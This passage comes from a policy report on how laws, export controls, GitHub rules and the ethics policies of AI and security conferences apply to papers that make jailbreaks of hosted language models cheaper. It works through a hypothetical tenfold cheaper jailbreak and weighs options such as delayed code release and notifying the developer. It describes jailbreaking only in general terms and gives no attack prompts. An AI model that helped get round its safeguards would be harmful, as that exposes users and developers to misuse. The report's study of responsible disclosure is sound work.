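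Both laws concern tools for computer crimes such as unauthorised access. They weren't written with chatbots in mind, and it isn't clear how far they apply to jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets a model to write malware might count as assisting such a crime, but one that gets it to explain a poison is harder to fit under either law, especially if the user has an ordinary account with the service.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, bases those controls on the tool rather than the person. In December 2013, its members added controls on systems for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", and on technology for developing it. Such software evades monitoring or defeats protections to take data or change how a program runs. Security researchers complained that they might need a licence to send a foreign colleague the details of a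 flaw. In December 2017, the members narrowed the wording to cover "command and control" of intrusion software and exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

The Wassenaar controls don't apply to software and technology in the public domain. A company may therefore need a licence to export a private tool, while anyone can put a similar one online for free. Members use performance thresholds for some goods, such as powerful computers, so they could in principle control only the fastest attack tools. They haven't, so making an intrusion tool ten times faster doesn't change its status. The US order of June 2026 restricted Anthropic's models rather than the jailbreak.

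GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, restricts exploits mainly when attackers are using them to cause harm. In March 2021 it removed a researcher's exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email software while attackers were breaking into unpatched servers around the world. Researchers objected, partly because GitHub appeared to be protecting its owner's product. Its revised policy, published that June, explicitly allows exploits and other dual-use security research but bans using the site to support attacks in progress. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may also restrict dual-use code. It might restrict a more efficient tool sooner if the tool's ease of use led to such abuse, but it would be responding to the abuse rather than to the added efficiency.

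A researcher who published a faster version of a known jailbreak in good faith would therefore probably break none of these rules, however much faster it was. Whether to publish is mostly up to the researcher and the conference that reviews the paper.

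## How AI and security conferences review attack papers

Researchers publish most attack papers at conferences, where their peers decide which to accept. The main AI conferences are NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the leading conferences on language processing, and USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy are among the top four in computer security. All of them have rules that could apply to a paper on a cheaper jailbreak, but these rules contain very little about cost.

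### What the venues ask of authors

Every NeurIPS author must fill in a checklist that includes a question about harmful uses. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, reviewers can flag a paper for an ethics committee, whose members can comment on it but can't reject it. Only the program chairs can reject it, in extreme cases and "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". In its May call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". When NeurIPS has rejected papers for gross violations, it has invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

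ICLR recommends but doesn't require an ethics statement for its 2027 conference. The suggested topics include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications". Authors must also accept a code of ethics, last reviewed in August 2020, and ICLR may refuse work that violates it.

Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, which applied to the 2026 conference, authors should discuss risks "directly associated with the proposed methods". Reviewers can flag a paper under six categories, none of which is specifically about attacks. The example under "Privacy and Security" is about personal data, so a reviewer worried about a jailbreak would probably choose the category for inappropriate applications, where the example is weapons.

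The ACL conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, which asks authors to complete a checklist and discuss the possible effects of their work on society. Starting with EMNLP 2025, accepted papers appear with their completed checklists attached (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Misleading answers can get a paper rejected without a full review. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* lists dual use among the issues reviewers may raise. Yet ACL advises conference organisers that ethics chairs should judge how researchers did the work, not "future uses beyond what authors discuss".

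USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in 2025, but in its preliminary call for 2027 it strongly encourages an ethics appendix without requiring one. It expects most papers to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to save their effort for work with "new and/or substantive risk of harm".

Authors submitting to the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy must fill in a field on ethics, but can answer "None". Those who develop new tools, including new kinds of attack, should discuss "whether and how these tools could be used for harm".

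| Venue | Ethics statement | Who looks into concerns | Who can reject on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Compulsory checklist | Ethics reviewers, if someone flags the paper | Program chairs |
| ICLR 2027 | Optional, up to one page | Reviewers and the area chair | The conference |
| ICML 2026 | Discussion of direct risks | Ethics reviewers, if someone flags the paper | Not stated in the guidelines |
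| ACL conferences | Compulsory checklist | Ethics reviewers and chairs | Ordinary reviewers and area chairs |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Optional appendix | All reviewers | Program committee and its chairs |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Compulsory field | Research ethics committee, if someone flags the paper | Program chairs, on the committee's advice |

The ACL entry in the last column comes from ACL's *ethical review recommendations*, which say that having an ethics committee shouldn't stop ordinary reviewers from rejecting a paper over ethical concerns.

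The security venues are much firmer than the AI conferences about telling the developer. USENIX's guidelines for its 2026 conference expect researchers to "disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they are discovered". USENIX may reject a paper if its authors haven't done so before submitting it, unless they make a convincing case for waiting. The 2027 call doesn't repeat this rule and only encourages authors to consult the earlier guidelines. The IEEE symposium requires authors to disclose by the time they reply to the reviewers. It doesn't accept papers conditionally, so it can't accept one on the promise of a later disclosure. USENIX can accept a paper subject to changes, which could include a fuller discussion of its risks.

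The NeurIPS code says authors who expose a vulnerability "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This helps little when the owner has no procedure for jailbreaks, as was true of several large developers in August 2026. ICLR's code tells researchers to disclose problems "to the appropriate parties" but doesn't say when, and ICML's guidelines don't mention disclosure.

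These rules are for people who have found a vulnerability. A researcher who makes a public jailbreak ten times cheaper has arguably not found one, and could say in good faith that the developer already knows about the jailbreak. But the developer may not know that the attack now costs a tenth as much, and the rules don't clearly cover that.

### Whether lower cost counts as a harm

The USENIX guidelines and the NeurIPS checklist refer to speed most clearly, and they treat it in opposite ways. The 2026 USENIX guidelines use "more rapid vulnerability finding" as an example of progress that could help both defenders and adversaries, and ask authors to think about both. Under these guidelines, authors should therefore weigh a gain in speed even if it creates no new kind of harm.

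In its 2026 checklist, NeurIPS asks authors to point out any "direct path" from their work to a harmful use. For example, someone who improves the quality of image generators might mention deepfakes, but someone who invents a generic algorithm for training neural networks needn't mention that it could help people make deepfake generators faster. NeurIPS (2022) had the same exemption in its checklist, before ChatGPT was released and researchers began jailbreaking it.

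The exemption is for generic algorithms, so it shouldn't cover a method whose purpose is to speed up jailbreaks. But many speedups come from a mathematical shortcut that also works elsewhere. If researchers presented the shortcut as a general method and jailbreaking as one of five applications, they would have a better claim to the exemption, even though their code would help an attacker just as much. ICML similarly excuses authors from dealing fully with general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways", but the misuse of a jailbreak is foreseeable and not speculative.

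The NeurIPS checklist includes "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among possible ways to reduce harm. That makes sense for a classifier that protects users, but the same improvements make an attack more dangerous.

NeurIPS's older *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) took attacks more seriously. It warned that a new attack could give "unbalanced power to malicious entities" and said reviewers would expect defences alongside it. The 2026 checklist says only that authors "could also discuss" such measures. The older guidelines also noted that real-world effects often come from the combined progress of many papers, which makes it hard to hold any one paper responsible. This is especially true of efficiency research, where gains multiply across papers but each set of reviewers sees only one paper.

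The history of the conferences' ethics rules may explain why they barely cover cost. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from the top four security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call in 2013, in a single sentence, and the IEEE symposium followed in 2017. Both set up ethics committees in 2022. Interviewees attributed this partly to the uproar over a paper accepted at the IEEE symposium in 2021, for which researchers had sent deliberately flawed code to the Linux project without permission. That scandal was about the researchers' conduct, whereas publishing a faster jailbreak can help criminals even if the researchers behaved impeccably.

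### A faster jailbreak under review

Suppose researchers cut the number of queries a public jailbreak needs to get past a hosted model's safeguards from 500 to 50. The new version gets the same answers, and the researchers want to release their code.

A NeurIPS paper presenting a cheaper version of a known jailbreak would have to mention misuse in its checklist. It wouldn't have to describe any safeguards, because the checklist's question about them covers the release of data and models, not attack programs. Another question asks how much computing the experiments took, so a reviewer could see how little the attack now needs. If someone flagged the paper, the ethics reviewers would probably suggest a longer discussion or a defence. The program chairs seem very unlikely to treat a tenfold saving as a gross violation.

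The researchers could leave out an ethics statement at ICLR without breaking a rule, though a reviewer might ask for one. They would need to discuss the risk at ICML, but a paragraph would probably satisfy the guidelines.

The ACL advice gives authors an incentive to leave out possible misuse. If ethics chairs consider only the future uses that authors discuss, authors who don't mention that criminals could save money may avoid scrutiny on that point. The checklist reduces this problem by asking all authors about possible harms. NeurIPS addresses it more directly by telling reviewers to reward authors for being frank about negative effects.

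The 2026 USENIX rules would have required the most work. The researchers would have had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, say what they had done to limit the harm, and justify both the work and its publication. Under the 2027 call, they could argue that automatic search for jailbreaks is an established approach that needs little analysis. The 2026 guidelines warn authors against assuming that the ethical case for earlier work carries over, because the balance of benefits and harms may have changed. By that reasoning, the publication of the 500-query version doesn't settle whether to publish the 50-query version.

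Both security venues ask researchers who experiment on live services to limit the burden on the provider. This rule favours the faster attack, because 50 queries impose a tenth of the burden of 500.

The IEEE symposium could also criticise the paper without rejecting it. It publishes each accepted paper with a short review listing the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns, and the authors can publish a reply. A public note that the researchers had released a one-click tool before the developer could respond might embarrass them more than a private request for changes would.

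The paper would probably meet the ethical standards of all six venues if the researchers described the risks reasonably and told the developer. Reviewers are more likely to reject it because they think a faster version of an old attack adds too little knowledge, which is the sort of judgement about value that Rando wants them to make.

### What authors write about risk

Recent papers on cheaper attacks vary in how useful their remarks on risk would be to a reviewer. *Blind Compliance* argues that jailbreaks already circulate, but almost any jailbreak paper could argue the same. Spotify's researchers and the Jailbreak Foundry team are more specific, because they identify what may get cheaper or easier. The MLCommons team went further and shared the details of its attacks only with the models' owners.

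The MLCommons approach gives a reviewer the most to check because it consists of actions, whereas admitting that research is dual use does not commit anyone to anything. In a useful statement for the hypothetical paper, the researchers would specify which models the saving applies to, what an attacker pays before and after, and whether the developers have confirmed that their current safeguards stop the attack. They would also specify which parts they are withholding and until when.

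To measure how often security papers discuss ethics, Hantke and colleagues searched accepted papers from the field's top four conferences from 2000 to 2024 for terms such as "review board" and "ethical concerns". Hardly any papers used at least one of these terms until the late 2000s, but by 2024 the share had reached 22.3 per cent.

| Conference | Accepted papers in 2024 with ethics terms |
|---|---|
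| USENIX Security | 28.3% |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 23.0% |
| NDSS | 20.7% |
| ACM CCS | 16.5% |

The count measures vocabulary, so a single phrase about a review board scores the same as a full page on misuse. Some of the rise may also come from growth in research with human participants, where ethics sections are routine. The researchers tried to make a separate list of terms for attack research but found the field too broad. The study therefore doesn't show how many attack papers discuss misuse or reduced attack costs.

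Hantke and colleagues left out 2025 because USENIX Security's new requirement for an ethics section would have distorted the trend. Over 20 per cent of submissions failed in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked the section. Authors respond to rules with such consequences, but several interviewees warned that too much regulation encourages mere compliance, such as having an AI model write the ethics section.

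### The pressure to release code

Conferences also want other researchers to be able to check a result, and releasing the code is the simplest way to allow that. This matters especially for efficiency papers, because a claimed tenfold saving may depend on a weak comparison or a lucky choice of model. Reviewers and red teams can't easily check for either problem without the code.

USENIX has set stricter rules for openness than for restraint. For 2027, it requires an appendix on sharing code and data but makes the ethics appendix optional. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, which applied to the 2026 conference, authors who didn't share their materials faced "immediate rejection", even after conditional acceptance.

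USENIX makes exceptions for dangerous material. In 2026, it let authors withhold code to stop people from using an attack "before defenses are deployed", as long as they explained why. But it accepted papers only on the condition that any code supplied at submission stayed public, so authors who didn't want an attack program to circulate had reason to withhold it from reviewers too. The 2027 call fixes this by letting authors give reviewers the code in confidence, state that they won't publish it, and cite "adversarial risk" as the reason.

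AI conferences put less pressure on authors to share code. NeurIPS says it can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, but it requires some reasonable way to reproduce the results. In its call for research materials, the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy strongly encourages authors to share their code. ICLR also encourages authors to submit code, but the usual ways of doing so make it public along with the paper. To show code only to reviewers and area chairs, authors have to wait until the discussion opens and post a link in a restricted comment. An author who doesn't know about that option could publish an attack tool by accident.

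### Ways to release less than everything

Researchers can delay releasing the code, give it only to people who ask, leave out the working attack, or notify the developer first. They can also combine these measures.

A delay is most useful if the developer repairs the weakness during it. Even without a repair, a delay shortens the head start that a cheaper attack gives people who couldn't afford the old one. Suppose again that a new method cuts the price of a jailbreak from $10,000 to $1,000, and that prices fall 13-fold a year anyway. The table shows how long attackers with different budgets would have to wait to afford the jailbreak, assuming they can't use the method without the code.

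| Attacker's budget | No new method | Code released at once | Code released after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 3 months | no wait | 3 months |
| $1,000 | 11 months | no wait | 6 months |
| $500 | 14 months | 3 months | 6 months |

The delay removes the whole benefit for the attacker with $5,000, who could afford the old method before the new code came out. It removes a little over half the benefit for the attacker with $1,000 and about a quarter for the one with $500. Defenders without the code also wait six months, so it makes sense to give some of them access earlier.

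USENIX already lets authors ask it to hold an accepted paper until the conference opens. In the first cycle for 2027, final papers are due by 14 January and the conference opens on 11 August, so a paper could be held for nearly seven months. That should be ample time to retrain a classifier for a hosted model.

Access on request keeps a tool away from casual misusers, but someone has to vet the applicants. Vetting by the company that sells Cobalt Strike didn't keep it away from criminals, and a doctoral student handling requests has far fewer means of checking applicants. Strict vetting could also exclude small outside testers, who probably gain most from cheaper attacks but may not belong to a well-known institution. Sharing only with a few established test teams is safer and easier to manage, but competent testers outside those teams wouldn't get access.

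Leaving out the working attack works better for a paper that reveals a new weakness, which can be described and supported with censored answers, than for an efficiency paper, whose contribution is the more efficient method itself. NeurIPS says that a paper whose main contribution is an algorithm "should make it clear how to reproduce that algorithm". Researchers can still withhold finished prompts and a polished program. This protects against copying, but AI agents like Jailbreak Foundry's can now rebuild many attacks from the paper alone, though less effectively than when they have the original code.

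Notifying the developer before publication withholds the least from legitimate users, since the researchers can publish everything afterwards. It also lets the developer check whether its existing block stops the cheaper version, which the researchers may be unable to determine themselves. But notice achieves little if nobody at the company responds, and for copies of a model that people have already downloaded, delaying publication only postpones the savings for attackers.

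### Papers that are public before review

A common objection is that conferences act too late. Researchers often post a preprint, sometimes with code, before any reviewer has seen the paper. NeurIPS, ICLR, USENIX and the IEEE symposium all allow this. In the first 2027 cycle of USENIX Security, papers were due on 25 August 2026 and authors were due to hear the result on 3 December. An attack posted on the day of submission would have been public for 100 days before the decision, and rejecting the paper wouldn't have taken it offline.

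ICLR is less able to prevent harm because it makes all submissions public on its own site after the decisions, including the ones it rejects. Rejecting a harmful paper therefore withholds the conference's approval but doesn't keep the paper from the public. Authors who withdraw a paper after the deadline, perhaps because they have realised how dangerous it is, can't have it deleted.

Researchers want their papers accepted, so a conference's disclosure rule can influence what they do long before a reviewer reads anything. Such a rule works best when the deadline for notifying the developer is early. The 2026 USENIX guidelines required authors to notify the developer before submitting, so those who complied and posted a preprint on the day they submitted would already have told the developer. The IEEE deadline comes during the review, so authors can meet it and still publish the attack weeks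 before telling the developer.

The incentive also has limits. Researchers at companies, independent hackers and people who post jailbreaks for fun may not care about conference acceptance. Authors can also move a paper from a strict venue to a lenient one, and Hantke and colleagues found that the security conferences' requirements differ and keep changing. They propose a body to coordinate ethics policy across the conferences, which would make such moves harder.

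Conferences probably have more influence over whether researchers release code than over whether they release papers. Many researchers would post the paper whatever the rules were, but cleaning up research code so that strangers can run it takes time, and some do it mainly because a conference expects it. For a cheaper jailbreak, that work also produces the packaged tool that unskilled attackers need. A conference could ease this pressure by letting reviewers check the code in confidence and not penalizing authors for withholding it. USENIX's 2027 call now allows this, but it lets authors decide what counts as adversarial risk.
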